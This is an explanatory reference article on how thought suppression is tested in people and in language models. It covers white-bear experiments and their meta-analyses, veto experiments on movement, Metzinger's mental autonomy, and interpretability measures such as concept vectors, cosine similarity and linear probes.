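# Testing whether people and AI systems can suppress or redirect their own thoughts

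## Thoughts, suppression and how each is measured

Thought suppression is the attempt to keep a particular thought out of mind, or to end it once it has come. Psychologists have tested it in the laboratory since 1987, when Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear. Researchers have since given a similar instruction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instructed Claude models to copy out a sentence and not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while doing so.

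An observer can't judge success from outward behaviour in either case. A person may sit quietly for five minutes while thinking of the bear throughout. A model may copy the sentence correctly whether or not its internal computations relate to aquariums, and Lindsey's prompt makes the text even less informative by forbidding the model to write anything else. The model should therefore write the same words whether it is told to think about aquariums or told not to, so any difference would have to be in its internal computations.

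A main question in these experiments is whether success shows veto control (the capacity to deliberately inhibit, suspend or end one's own ongoing mental processes) or only compliance with an instruction. To answer it, experimenters first need a way to tell whether the unwanted content was present.

### Suppression, redirection and not mentioning

In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review of the human research, Niczyporuk (2025) defines thought suppression as a deliberate attempt to keep unwanted content out of mind when it threatens to intrude or has just intruded. This excludes avoiding places that bring back a bad memory and going into therapy to have fewer such memories in the future.

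People can pursue this goal in more than one way. In direct suppression, they stop the thought and put nothing in its place. In redirection, which psychologists usually call thought substitution, they think of something else instead, such as lunch when trying not to think of a white bear. Benoit and Anderson (2012), in *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, had volunteers learn word pairs such as BEACH and AFRICA. Later, the volunteers saw the first word of some pairs and tried to keep the second out of mind. Of the 36 people whose data the paper reports, half used direct suppression and half used substitution. Both groups would have looked the same to an observer, who would have seen people lying in a scanner, looking at a word and apparently not thinking of its partner.

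Not mentioning something is less demanding than suppressing the thought of it, because it requires control only over speech or writing. A person keeping a secret at dinner may think of little else. In Lindsey's experiment, the model must avoid mentioning aquariums under both instructions, but it has to suppress the thought of them under only one.

Redirection is harder to isolate in a model because the copying task gives it other content to process at every word. If the model shows little trace of aquariums, the cause may just be that it was processing the sentence. Researchers can check this with a no-instruction baseline, taking the same measurement while the model copies the same sentence with no mention of aquariums in the prompt.

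### Evidence for a thought in a person

The oldest evidence is the person's own report. Participants usually press a key or speak up whenever the unwanted thought comes, which works only if they notice it. In *Unnoticed intrusions*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2013) measured how often people fail to notice such thoughts. They told 81 undergraduates to suppress thoughts of a former romantic partner and to press the space bar each time they noticed one. For half of the students, a question also appeared on screen about every thirty seconds, asking whether they had just been thinking of the partner. These students answered yes to 18% of the probes while reading and 22% while sitting quietly, although they had been told to report every such thought at once.

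The probes probably caught some of those thoughts a little before the students would have noticed and reported them. Baird and colleagues infer this because students who never saw the probe question pressed the bar about twice as often during reading (33.9 times on average, against 15.6). Even so, not pressing the bar doesn't show that the thought was absent. Reports also depend on what people count as the thought. Niczyporuk points out that it is unclear whether "thinking about a white bear" includes a thought about the animal's teeth or a passing memory of the instruction itself.

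Memory tests offer evidence of suppression that does not depend on people noticing their own thoughts. After people have repeatedly kept a learned word out of mind, experimenters test whether they recall it less well than words they learned and then left alone. The recall score is more objective than a key press, but it measures a later consequence of suppression and cannot show when the word came to mind.

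Researchers can record brain activity while a person tries to suppress a thought. They first scan people during a task in which the content is known, and use the scans to train a pattern classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to distinguish patterns of activity. They then apply it to the periods of suppression. In *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation*, participants suppressed memories of unpleasant scenes, and researchers used a separate task in the scanner to train a classifier to detect when a scene was being reactivated. This measure doesn't rely on participants' reports. However, a match shows only that the activity resembles the pattern the classifier learned, and further argument is needed to conclude that the person had a conscious thought.

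### Evidence for a thought in a model

Researchers can examine the text a language model writes, including what it writes about itself, and the numbers it computes while producing that text. A model will answer if asked whether it is thinking about aquariums, but Lindsey cautions that models may make up claims about their mental states because they were trained on a great deal of writing in which people describe theirs. Researchers therefore rely mostly on the internal numbers. A model's "thought" here means a representation that researchers can measure in those numbers. The word does not imply that the model experiences anything, and Lindsey explicitly sets aside the question of subjective experience.

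A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. The activations are the numbers that the model computes anew for each text.

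At every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, typically with thousands of entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe how it changes. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. Both read the vector and add their result to it:

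new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Through attention, the word "aquariums" in the instruction can affect the activations at every token of the copied sentence. Modules only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. A low reading for aquariums could therefore mean either that no layer wrote the concept or that one layer wrote it and a later one cancelled it.

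The model chooses its next token from the residual stream after the last layer. A concept can therefore be strongly represented in the middle layers and have no effect on the text. Lindsey found this pattern in Claude Opus 4.1, where the representation of the word had faded to baseline by the final layer.

### From a word to a concept vector

To find a concept such as aquariums in a model's activations, researchers first need to know how the model represents it. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and records the residual stream, a vector of several thousand numbers, at one chosen layer on the token just before the reply begins. Lindsey then repeats this with many other words in place of "aquariums" and subtracts the average of those recordings from the aquarium recording. This largely removes whatever all the prompts share, such as being a request in English. The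 result is the concept vector, a direction in the space of possible activations that stands for the concept.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, use the same method with 99 comparison words and compute a separate vector for each concept at each layer. Because the model is about to talk about aquariums at the moment of recording, the vector may mix the concept with a readiness to speak of it, and the subtraction doesn't separate the two. This affects the interpretation of every result that relies on the method.

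### Projection and cosine similarity

Once researchers have a concept vector, they can measure how much of it an activation contains. The two common ways to do this can give different results, and an example with two numbers per vector instead of thousands is enough to show how.

Suppose the prompt about aquariums gives the activation (9, 4) and the average activation for other words is (2, 4). Subtracting the average leaves (7, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives the concept vector for aquariums, (1, 0), which points along the horizontal axis.

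The projection of an activation onto this direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For an activation of (5, 12), it is 5 × 1 + 12 × 0 = 5. The cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length. Here the length is the square root of 5² + 12², which is 13, so the cosine similarity is 5/13, or about 0.38. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. If every entry of the activation doubled, to (10, 24), the projection would double to 10 and the cosine similarity would stay the same.

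Now let the model copy a sentence under three conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 |
| "Think about aquariums" | (12, 5) | 13 | 12 | 0.92 |
| "Do not think about aquariums" | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |

Both measures rise under the instruction to think, but they move in opposite directions under the instruction not to think. The projection falls from 5 to 3, below the baseline, which looks like successful suppression. The cosine rises from 0.38 to 0.60, which looks like failed suppression. Both calculations are correct. The component along the aquarium direction has shrunk, but the whole vector has shrunk proportionally more, so that component makes up a larger share of what remains.

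The two measures can give different results in practice. Kowalski and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, not to think about a concept. In the model's later layers, the cosine stayed above the no-instruction baseline, but the activations also became shorter, which brought the projection back close to the baseline. Lindsey used the cosine, but Kowalski and colleagues prefer the projection because it reflects changes in both direction and length.

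The cosine and the projection each have advantages. Transformers rescale the residual stream before a module reads it, a step that the formula above leaves out. Rescaling removes much of any change in overall length, so in this respect the cosine is closer to what the next layer receives. The projection keeps the change in length, which the cosine discards. But raw projections from different layers are hard to compare because activations tend to grow longer with depth, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirms. Kowalski and colleagues address this by expressing each shift relative to how much the baseline varies from sentence to sentence. When the two measures disagree about suppression, it seems safest to report both, because the concept may appear to have "returned to baseline" only because the vector became shorter.

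### Linear probes

A linear probe's direction comes from training rather than subtraction. Researchers collect and label activations from texts that involve the concept and texts that do not. They then fit a weight for each entry of the vector, and a constant to add to the weighted sum, so that the total is high when the text involves the concept and low when it does not. In the toy example, weights of (1, 0) and a constant of −6 would give −1 with no instruction, 6 under "think" and −3 under "do not think". If any score above zero counted as a detection, the probe would flag the concept under "think" but not in the other two conditions.

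Probe results also bear on the choice between projection and cosine. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Scaling barely reduced accuracy, while probes trained on length alone stayed near chance. Information about concepts seems to lie mostly in the direction, which favours the cosine. But the probes were trained to detect whether a concept was present, and an instruction to suppress a concept could still change the length as well.

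A probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene, for example by adding the direction to the activations or removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. A low score is even harder to interpret. Probes and concept vectors both assume that a concept corresponds to a single straight direction, and Barez and colleagues list cases in which it does not. Even where researchers have found a direction that works, as they have for a model's refusal of harmful requests, the model may also represent the concept in ways that nobody has identified. The result also depends on the alarm threshold. Kowalski and colleagues set theirs so that a probe gives a false alarm on only 1% of trials without an instruction, which means a concept can raise the score somewhat and still go undetected.

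## What counts as a veto over one's own thoughts

A low reading on any of these measures shows at most that a thought was weak or absent at that moment, not why. The person or model may have stopped it, or it may have faded by itself or never come up. An experimenter testing for veto control therefore has to state beforehand what would count as exercising it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind, worked out an answer in two papers on mind wandering. Older experiments on stopping movements show how hard it is to test a claim that someone exercised a veto.

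### Metzinger's account of mental autonomy

Metzinger (2013), in *The myth of cognitive agency*, uses "mental autonomy", or M-autonomy, to mean the ability to control one's own mental functions, such as attention, memory and planning. Its central part is what he calls the veto component. A person has M-autonomy at a given moment if she could suspend or end any of her ongoing conscious mental processes, and knows that she could. She doesn't have to use this ability, so someone who lets a daydream run while knowing that she could stop it at any point has M-autonomy throughout.

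Metzinger distinguishes mental actions from mental behaviours. Multiplying 17 by 6 in one's head is a mental action, because the person has a goal, makes an effort and can stop halfway. A memory that turns up uninvited is a mental behaviour. It may be useful, but the person did not set out to have it and, on Metzinger's account, can't stop it while she is absorbed in it. A second-order mental action is directed at another mental process. Examples include ending a violent fantasy and deliberately prolonging a pleasant daydream, so stopping is only one form of control over thought. Every second-order action requires meta-awareness, which means the person has to notice what her mind is doing.

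Vetoing a thought need not involve reasoning. Metzinger (2015) argues in *M-Autonomy* that rational thought requires the ability to stop a mental process, but that a high degree of mental autonomy is possible without rational self-control. He defines M-autonomy by what it does, not what it is made of, so he accepts that a machine could in principle have it. He ascribes veto control to the whole person, never to a part of the brain. In a commentary on *M-Autonomy*, Krzysztof Dołęga adds that this person-level control depends on the system's capacity to represent its own mental states.

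### How much of life people spend without it

Metzinger claims that people lack M-autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives. He starts from research that puts mind wandering at 30–50% of waking life, and takes 40% as his working figure. To this he adds dreams and other thoughts during sleep, which people can hardly ever control. He estimates their length from how often people report such thoughts when researchers wake them. His figures for an average day are as follows:

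| Part of the day | Minutes of conscious experience | Minutes without M-autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Waking | 960 | 384 |
| REM sleep | 86 | 86 |
| Other sleep | 161 | 161 |
| Total | 1,207 | 631 |

By this count, people lack M-autonomy for 52% of their conscious lives, well short of two thirds. Even if mind wandering took up 50% of waking life, the top of the range, the share would be only 60%.

The estimate also assumes that people can't control their minds when they wander. Metzinger writes in places that people cannot end an episode of mind wandering while it lasts, but elsewhere he argues that they keep the ability and lose only the knowledge that they have it. Psychologists distinguish "zoning out", in which a person fails to notice that her mind has wandered, from "tuning out", in which she is aware of it. Under Metzinger's definition, only zoning out removes M-autonomy, so any survey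 that doesn't separate the two will overstate the loss. A survey of what people are thinking about also can't show whether they could have stopped, which can only be tested when they have a reason to try.

### Cancelling a movement

Researchers studied the veto in bodily movement long before anyone applied the idea to mind wandering. The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet studied the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that precedes voluntary movement. In *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action* (1985), he reported that it begins about 550 milliseconds before a spontaneous movement. His participants became aware of an intention to move only several hundred milliseconds after that, so the brain appeared to start the movement before the person had decided on it. Libet proposed that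 consciousness still had a role, because the person could let the movement go ahead or cancel it in the last 150 milliseconds or so before it happened.

Libet's evidence for a veto came from people who prepared to move at a prearranged time and then held the movement back in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds. But they knew from the start that they were going to cancel, so the result is weak evidence that people can stop an impulse on the spot. The readiness potential has also become harder to interpret. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a later review, describes experiments suggesting that the potential precedes arbitrary choices, such as when to flex a finger, but not more deliberate ones.

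Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested cancellation without letting people plan it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the same research group, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten participants each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing after it turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a classifier to predict when a press was coming. In the two later stages, a prediction from the classifier turned the light red on 60% of trials. On the other 40%, the light stayed green and the computer only recorded the time of the prediction. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became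 active.

Participants pressed in time on about two thirds of trials while the red light was random, but on only about one third once the classifier controlled it. On roughly 20% of trials they pressed despite the red light, and on roughly 15% they began to move but stopped before completing the press. They almost never moved if the light had turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active, even though the readiness potential starts more than a second before movement. The researchers concluded that people can cancel a movement the brain is already preparing, up to a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before it begins. *Probing for Intentions* gives an older estimate of about 130 milliseconds, which Matsuhashi and Hallett obtained by a different method. The point probably also varies from one movement to the next.

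On many of the remaining trials, the light turned red and the participant did not move. Either she had cancelled a movement early or the classifier had raised a false alarm when there was no movement to cancel. To tell these apart, the researchers looked for a drop in certain brain rhythms that accompanies preparation to move and has a different source from the readiness potential. They found the drop on these trials, but not when the red light had come at random. This suggests that participants really had cancelled a movement on at least some of these trials. Research on thought suppression faces the same difficulty, because a thought that someone stopped early and a thought that never began can both leave nothing to report.

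In this experiment, however, the decision to stop came from the computer. The same is true of the stop-signal task, a standard laboratory test of inhibition. In the version in *Evidence for parallel activation of the pre-supplementary motor area*, participants pressed a key as fast as they could when they saw a white arrow and tried not to press if it turned black. They succeeded on 56% of the trials with a black arrow, and stopping took them an estimated 210 milliseconds. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, compared this kind of stopping with a task in which the same participants decided, without any signal, whether to act or hold back. Even in that task, the experimenters had told them that holding back was an option.

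### Does the veto need to be free of causes?

Libet believed that decisions to cancel a movement, unlike decisions to move, might not arise from unconscious activity. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (*There Is No Free Won’t*, 2013) looked for such activity. Since a fully inhibited action leaves no behaviour to measure, they asked people to delay a key press briefly instead of withholding it. The colour of a circle indicated whether participants should press at once, press after the shortest possible delay, or choose between the two. On some trials it signalled that they should not press at all, which helped to keep them attentive.

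The design would fail if participants decided too early. Someone who has already decided to wait doesn't prepare a quick movement and so has nothing to inhibit. To keep participants ready to move, the researchers told them to press at once on 43% of the trials and paid them for responding quickly on those trials.

Brain recordings from 13 people showed, on average, more preparatory activity before free choices to press quickly than before free choices to delay. The difference occurred in the 150 milliseconds before the circle appeared, when participants didn't yet know whether they would have a choice. The difference was absent when the circle dictated the response. Filevich and colleagues conclude that decisions to inhibit may depend on unconscious brain activity, just as decisions to act do.

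The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers divided the 150 milliseconds into three periods, and a direct comparison of quick and delayed free choices was significant in only one of them (p = 0.024, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). They also counted the slower half of each person's free responses as inhibited, although a slow response can come from inattention or indecision. They point out, however, that quick and delayed responses differed by about 600 milliseconds, much more than ordinary lapses of attention would produce. A difference between averages shows only that earlier activity influenced the choice, not that it settled it.

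Even a much stronger result would not show that people lack the ability to veto. It would count against Libet's idea of a conscious decision with no prior cause, but a decision to stop can have causes in a person's own brain and still be hers. A test of veto control needs to establish whether the person decided to stop on her own or was responding to someone else's signal.

### Is thinking something people do?

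Philosophers disagree about whether a thought can be an action in the way a movement can. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argues that most thinking merely happens. On his view, a person can set her mind to a question and bring it back when it strays, but these acts only prepare for thoughts that then occur by themselves. If she is trying to remember the capital of Peru, she can't choose to think "Lima", because to choose it she would already have to be thinking of it.

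Alfred Mele, in *Mental Action: A Case Study* (2009), agrees that particular thoughts can simply come to mind but thinks that people still do something. Suppose someone tries to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". She doesn't choose "goat" before it comes to her, but she keeps to the task and stops at seven. Mele thinks that getting herself to think of seven such animals can be an intentional action. Joëlle Proust, who writes on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, emphasises how people assess such efforts. Before trying to recall a name, a person can judge whether she is likely to succeed. Once a name has come, she can judge whether it is right and whether to keep searching. For Proust, this self-assessment is part of what makes recalling the name a mental act.

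Philosophers disagree less about whether stopping a thought is an action than about whether having one is. Strawson allows that people can bring a straying mind back, and Mele and Proust would count that as an action too. It is also clear what a person does when she redirects her thoughts, since she turns to something else. Direct suppression is more puzzling, because she has no replacement to aim at and the thought may end on its own while she is trying to end it. Metzinger doubts even the experience of bringing one's mind back. His later paper *The Problem of Mental Action* describes the initiation of action as "a functionally adequate form of self-deception". If he is right, the feeling of having stopped a thought is poor evidence of having done so.

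### Five conditions for veto control

None of these accounts includes a checklist for experimenters. The five conditions below are this reference's own synthesis of those accounts, and other authors might choose different ones. "System" means a person or a model.

1. An unwanted mental process is under way.
2. The system detects it.
3. The detection causes the stopping.
4. The stopping is specific to that process.
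5. The system can start or withhold the stopping without being told.

The conditions are weaker than Metzinger's. He requires that the person consciously represent herself as able to stop, whereas the second condition requires only that the system detect the process. A system could therefore meet all five conditions without having M-autonomy in his full sense, and we still wouldn't know whether it had any conscious experience.

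A woman is reading a contract when her mind begins to replay that morning's quarrel with her brother. She notices, stops the replay and goes on reading. Nobody has asked her to stop, and she could have let it continue. This example meets all five conditions. Small changes to the story make each condition fail while leaving the others as intact as possible.

Suppose first that her brother's name appears on her phone. She mistakes her flash of irritation for the start of the replay and forces her attention back to the page. The replay had not begun, so there was no process to veto. If she had instead resolved at breakfast not to think about the quarrel and it never came to mind, that might be successful suppression, since suppression includes keeping a thought out, but it wouldn't be a veto of an ongoing process. The stop-signal task guards against such cases by telling participants not to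 wait for the black arrow.

In another version, the replay runs for several minutes without her noticing, until a colleague asks her about a clause in the contract. Her mind returns to the page and the replay of the quarrel stops, but she never detected it. This is zoning out, which is common. Baird's students missed many of the thoughts they had been told to report. The second condition fails here, and so does the third, because a detection that never occurred can't cause anything.

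A person can also notice a thought without that being what ends it. She might notice the replay just as it is fading by itself and later say that she put it out of her mind, though it would have ended anyway. Metzinger describes a similar case in which a meditator may report that she realised she was daydreaming and turned her attention back to her breath, when unconscious processes had already redirected it. He suggests that people may need to take credit in this way to preserve a coherent picture of themselves as in control. A sincere report of stopping a thought therefore can't establish the third condition. That requires evidence that the thought would have continued if the person had not noticed it.

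Suppose she notices the replay and takes a sedative that puts her to sleep. This isn't specific, because it stops all her other thinking along with the quarrel. Metzinger mentions a more drastic case, damage to the medial frontal cortex after which mind wandering stops altogether, and nobody would call that control. Redirection can be partly specific. Reciting the alphabet may drive out both the quarrel and the contract. Returning to the contract is more selective, though it would have displaced a daydream about her holidays just as well. Because specificity is a matter of degree, a tester has to check what else disappeared along with the unwanted thought.

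Finally, a colleague might see her frowning and tell her to stop brooding about her brother. She notices that she is brooding, and stops. The first four conditions hold, and she may be using the same ability she would use on her own. But she is also complying with an instruction, so the episode doesn't show that she would ever stop without the colleague. Instructions differ in how much they leave the person to decide. The red light in the duel signalled when participants should stop. A meditation teacher who tells pupils to return to the breath whenever a thought comes sets the goal in advance, but the pupils have to notice the thought and choose the moment themselves. The whole decision comes from the person only when nobody else has set the goal.

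The fifth condition also requires that she be able to refrain from stopping the replay. She might notice it and let it run because she wants to work out what to say to her brother that evening. If noticing the replay always ended it, whatever she wanted, the stopping would be closer to a reflex, like blinking at a puff of air. The blink is a quick and specific response to something her nervous system has detected, but she can hardly hold it back.

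## Asking people not to think of a white bear

In the best-known test of thought suppression, the experimenter chooses a thought and tells people to keep it out of mind. People don't make the decision to stop themselves, so the test can't meet the fifth condition for veto control. It can still show whether they notice the thought when it comes and how soon it ends. The white bear comes from Dostoevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863), according to *Thought Suppression*, a Harvard University page from Wegner's laboratory.

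### The 1987 procedure

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) tested 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student first read instructions to keep describing aloud whatever came to mind, without explaining or justifying it, and then practised alone for five minutes while a tape recorder ran.

The experimenter came back with new instructions. For the next five minutes, half of the students had to keep thinking aloud but try not to think of a white bear. They had to ring a bell every time they said "white bear" or thought of one. For another five minutes, they had to try to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell each time. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order. Wegner and colleagues called the two periods suppression and expression.

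Coders listened to the tapes and counted three events: a bell ring together with a spoken mention of the bear, a bell ring alone, and a mention alone. The averages per student were as follows, with totals added here:

| Order | Event | Suppression period | Expression period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression first | Bell and mention | 1.36 | 8.00 |
| | Bell only | 4.71 | 7.71 |
| | Mention only | 0.23 | 6.35 |
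| | Total | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Expression first | Bell and mention | 2.75 | 6.96 |
| | Bell only | 4.09 | 4.86 |
| | Mention only | 0.43 | 4.56 |
| | Total | 7.27 | 16.38 |

No group kept the bear out completely. Students reported it more than once a minute while trying not to think of it, though far more often when trying to think of it. The expression column shows a surprising rebound. Students who had just spent five minutes suppressing the bear reported it about 22 times, against 16 for students who started with expression. The students who suppressed first also rang the bell more often as the five minutes of expression went on, while in every other period the rate fell.

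Later accounts are often imprecise about what the students were doing when the rebound appeared. *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation* (Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth, 2014), for example, describes the second period as a free-thought exercise, but Wegner and colleagues had asked the students to try to think of the bear. The original result therefore shows that people produced a thought more readily on request after suppressing it, not that the thought came back against their wishes. The version Niczyporuk describes as standard today lets people think about anything in the last period, which comes closer to testing whether the thought returns unwanted.

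The tapes also showed that during suppression, the thought of the bear almost always came when a student had finished a sentence or a train of thought and fallen silent. Many students had said early on that they would think of something else, and this seemed to work for as long as they had something else to talk about.

### One fixed distractor

Wegner and colleagues attributed the rebound to how people distract themselves. A student trying not to think of the bear might turn to the light switch, find it dull, and move on to the carpet and then to her plans for the evening. Because she thinks of each one as something other than a white bear, it becomes linked to the bear. When she is later free to think of the bear, things in the room remind her of it. If this is right, a person who always uses the same distractor should form fewer such links and have a smaller rebound.

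Their second experiment tested this prediction and was also an early test of redirection. It repeated the two original conditions and added a group that suppressed first but was told to try to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. Usable recordings came from 49 students. In the expression period, students who had suppressed without a set distractor reported the bear about 34 times. Those given the Volkswagen instruction reported it 21 times, significantly less often, and those who started with expression reported it 15 times.

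Thinking of the car did not clearly help while students were suppressing the bear. Students given the Volkswagen instruction reported the bear about 6 times in five minutes, compared with 9 for those who suppressed first without it and 4 for those who suppressed second, and Wegner and colleagues found no reliable reduction. This is partly because students were told to think of the car only after the bear had come to mind, which could shorten an intrusion but was unlikely to prevent the first one. Students who mentioned the car more often also tended to report the bear more often, as expected if each thought of the bear prompted a thought of the car.

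One prediction was that students who used the car more as a distractor would have a smaller rebound. The data showed no such relation, though with only 17 students in the group, a real one could easily have gone undetected. The result is stronger evidence for giving people a single distractor than for the explanation in terms of reminders.

This experiment also timed how long students talked about the bear. While trying to suppress the thought, they talked about it for less than 9 seconds in total, which Wegner and colleagues put at about 1.4 seconds per thought. The same calculation for the expression periods gives roughly 3 to 4 seconds per thought. Students apparently noticed the bear and dropped the subject, which is consistent with vetoing the thought. But the experiment timed only speech, and students may have kept thinking about the bear for a while after they stopped talking about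 it.

### An effortful search and an automatic monitor

Wegner later proposed a broader theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), in which an attempt to control one's mind starts two processes. An effortful operating process searches for contents that fit the intended state, which for someone avoiding white bears are thoughts of anything else. A monitoring process searches for contents that don't fit, in this case thoughts of white bears, to check whether the operating process is needed. It runs automatically and takes little mental capacity.

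Normally the operating process has the stronger effect, and the person thinks mostly of other things. But the monitor can only look for white bears by staying sensitive to them, so the idea still comes to mind easily. If the person also has to remember a long number, doing so interferes with the effortful search for distractors but barely affects the monitor. The forbidden thought should then come to mind more easily because she is trying to avoid it. *When the Antidote is the Poison*, a later summary of the theory, adds stress, distraction and time pressure to the kinds of mental load that should have this effect.

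The theory predicts the reverse for people who try to concentrate on the bear. Their monitor looks for anything other than bears, so load should make their minds wander. Under enough load, people trying to avoid a thought should therefore have it more readily than people trying to concentrate on it.

Wegner, Erber and Zanakos tested the same idea on mood in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993). Volunteers recalled a happy or a sad event while trying to make their mood better or worse. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do. Those who also had to rehearse a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction. A second experiment found a similar pattern for thoughts related to mood, which became more accessible when people tried to avoid them under mental load.

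In this theory, the monitor detects unwanted thoughts, but nothing shuts them down directly. When the monitor detects a thought of a white bear, the operating process searches for something else to think about. On this account, a person who follows the plain instruction not to think of a white bear is redirecting her thoughts to a series of distractors she chooses as she goes. The white-bear procedure can't show whether people can also end a thought without replacing it.

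### What the meta-analyses found

*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), the first large meta-analysis on this topic, pooled the results of many studies and found a small to moderate rebound. The size of the rebound depended on the target thought and on how researchers counted it. People with clinical diagnoses did not rebound more than others, though few studies had included them. *Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) likewise found mostly small differences between people with and without psychological disorders.

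*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) was the first paper to separate studies with mental load from studies without it. It pooled 31 studies that compared suppressing a thought with deliberately concentrating on it. It used Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A positive value means that people who suppressed the target thought had more of it, or that it came to mind more easily.

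| Period | Comparisons | People | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | *d* corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| After suppression (rebound) | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | −0.07 |

Without cognitive load, people who tried to suppress a thought had it much less than people who tried to concentrate on it. With load, they had it somewhat more than people who tried to concentrate on it, as Wegner predicted. The rebound was small and did not clearly depend on load, but only three of the 41 rebound comparisons involved load.

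The last column estimates what the average would be if journals didn't tend to publish small studies mainly when they find something striking. With this correction, there is no detectable rebound. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as final, because the method works poorly when results vary as widely as these do. Still, Niczyporuk points out that the effect was in the opposite direction from a rebound in 46% of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues pooled, and in 18% of those in the 2001 analysis.

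The effect of load is less certain than the table suggests. Of the seven comparisons with load, five used indirect measures, such as the speed of responses to related words, and all five found more of the forbidden thought. The other two used people's own reports and found less of it. Among the studies without load, only one comparison during suppression used a covert or indirect measure, and it also found more of the forbidden thought (*d* = 0.99). Wang and colleagues suspect that the type of measure matters as well as load, but there are too few studies to tell how much of the difference comes from each.

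Recent work has added little support for the rebound. *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect*, an unreviewed bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, attempted a replication with 61 first-year students and found no rebound. Its manipulation checks also found no significant effects, so the instructions may not have worked. Niczyporuk concludes from the whole literature that healthy people can suppress thoughts for a while, and that the evidence for a later rebound is insufficient. Wang and colleagues call for large replications at several laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance.

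### Choosing the target and the comparison group

A white bear is a convenient target because few people have strong feelings about it and it seldom comes to mind unprompted. For the same reason, it may be a poor guide to the thoughts people want to suppress. *Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts* gave some students the white bear and others a negative thought that had recently troubled them. Thoughts of the bear declined during the experiment, but students who first suppressed their own negative thought had nearly three times as many of those thoughts afterwards. Among the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, the largest increase also came from personal intrusive thoughts, which 32 people suppressed or dwelt on in daily life over four days (*d* = 1.67 during suppression).

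But such thoughts also have causes outside the experiment. A student worried about money will meet reminders of it all week, whatever she does in the laboratory. To isolate the effect of suppression, a tester needs a comparison group that has the same kind of thought but doesn't suppress it. Purdon and Clark did this in *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals* (2001), randomly assigning 219 people to suppress or not suppress a neutral, positive or obsessional thought.

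Strongly emotional thoughts don't always rebound after suppression either. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised not imagining particular fears. The more intense a fear had been, the more its vividness fell after the training. Three months later, people recalled the suppressed fears about as well as fears they hadn't suppressed, and vividness had fallen by similar amounts for both. The study used a different procedure from the white-bear experiments, so that procedure might still produce a rebound with the same fears.

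The meaning of a low count of bear thoughts depends on the comparison group. Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppression with concentration, because the theory's prediction is sharpest for that comparison. Their large negative effect therefore shows only that people think of a bear less when they try to avoid it than when they try to think of it. Part of that gap arises because concentrating makes people think of the bear more. The effect is consistent with suppression producing either fewer or more thoughts of the bear than leaving people alone would.

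Many experiments therefore let the comparison group think freely. Its members still have to be told about the white bear so that they can report thinking of it. Without the mention, they would probably go five minutes without thinking of it, and even someone who suppressed the thought well would seem to have failed by comparison. Because both groups have heard about the bear, the difference between them measures the effect of the instruction to suppress. Researchers can instead use a comparison group that was never told about the bear to measure the combined effect of the mention and the instruction, but they can then count only the thoughts of the bear that this group happens to say aloud.

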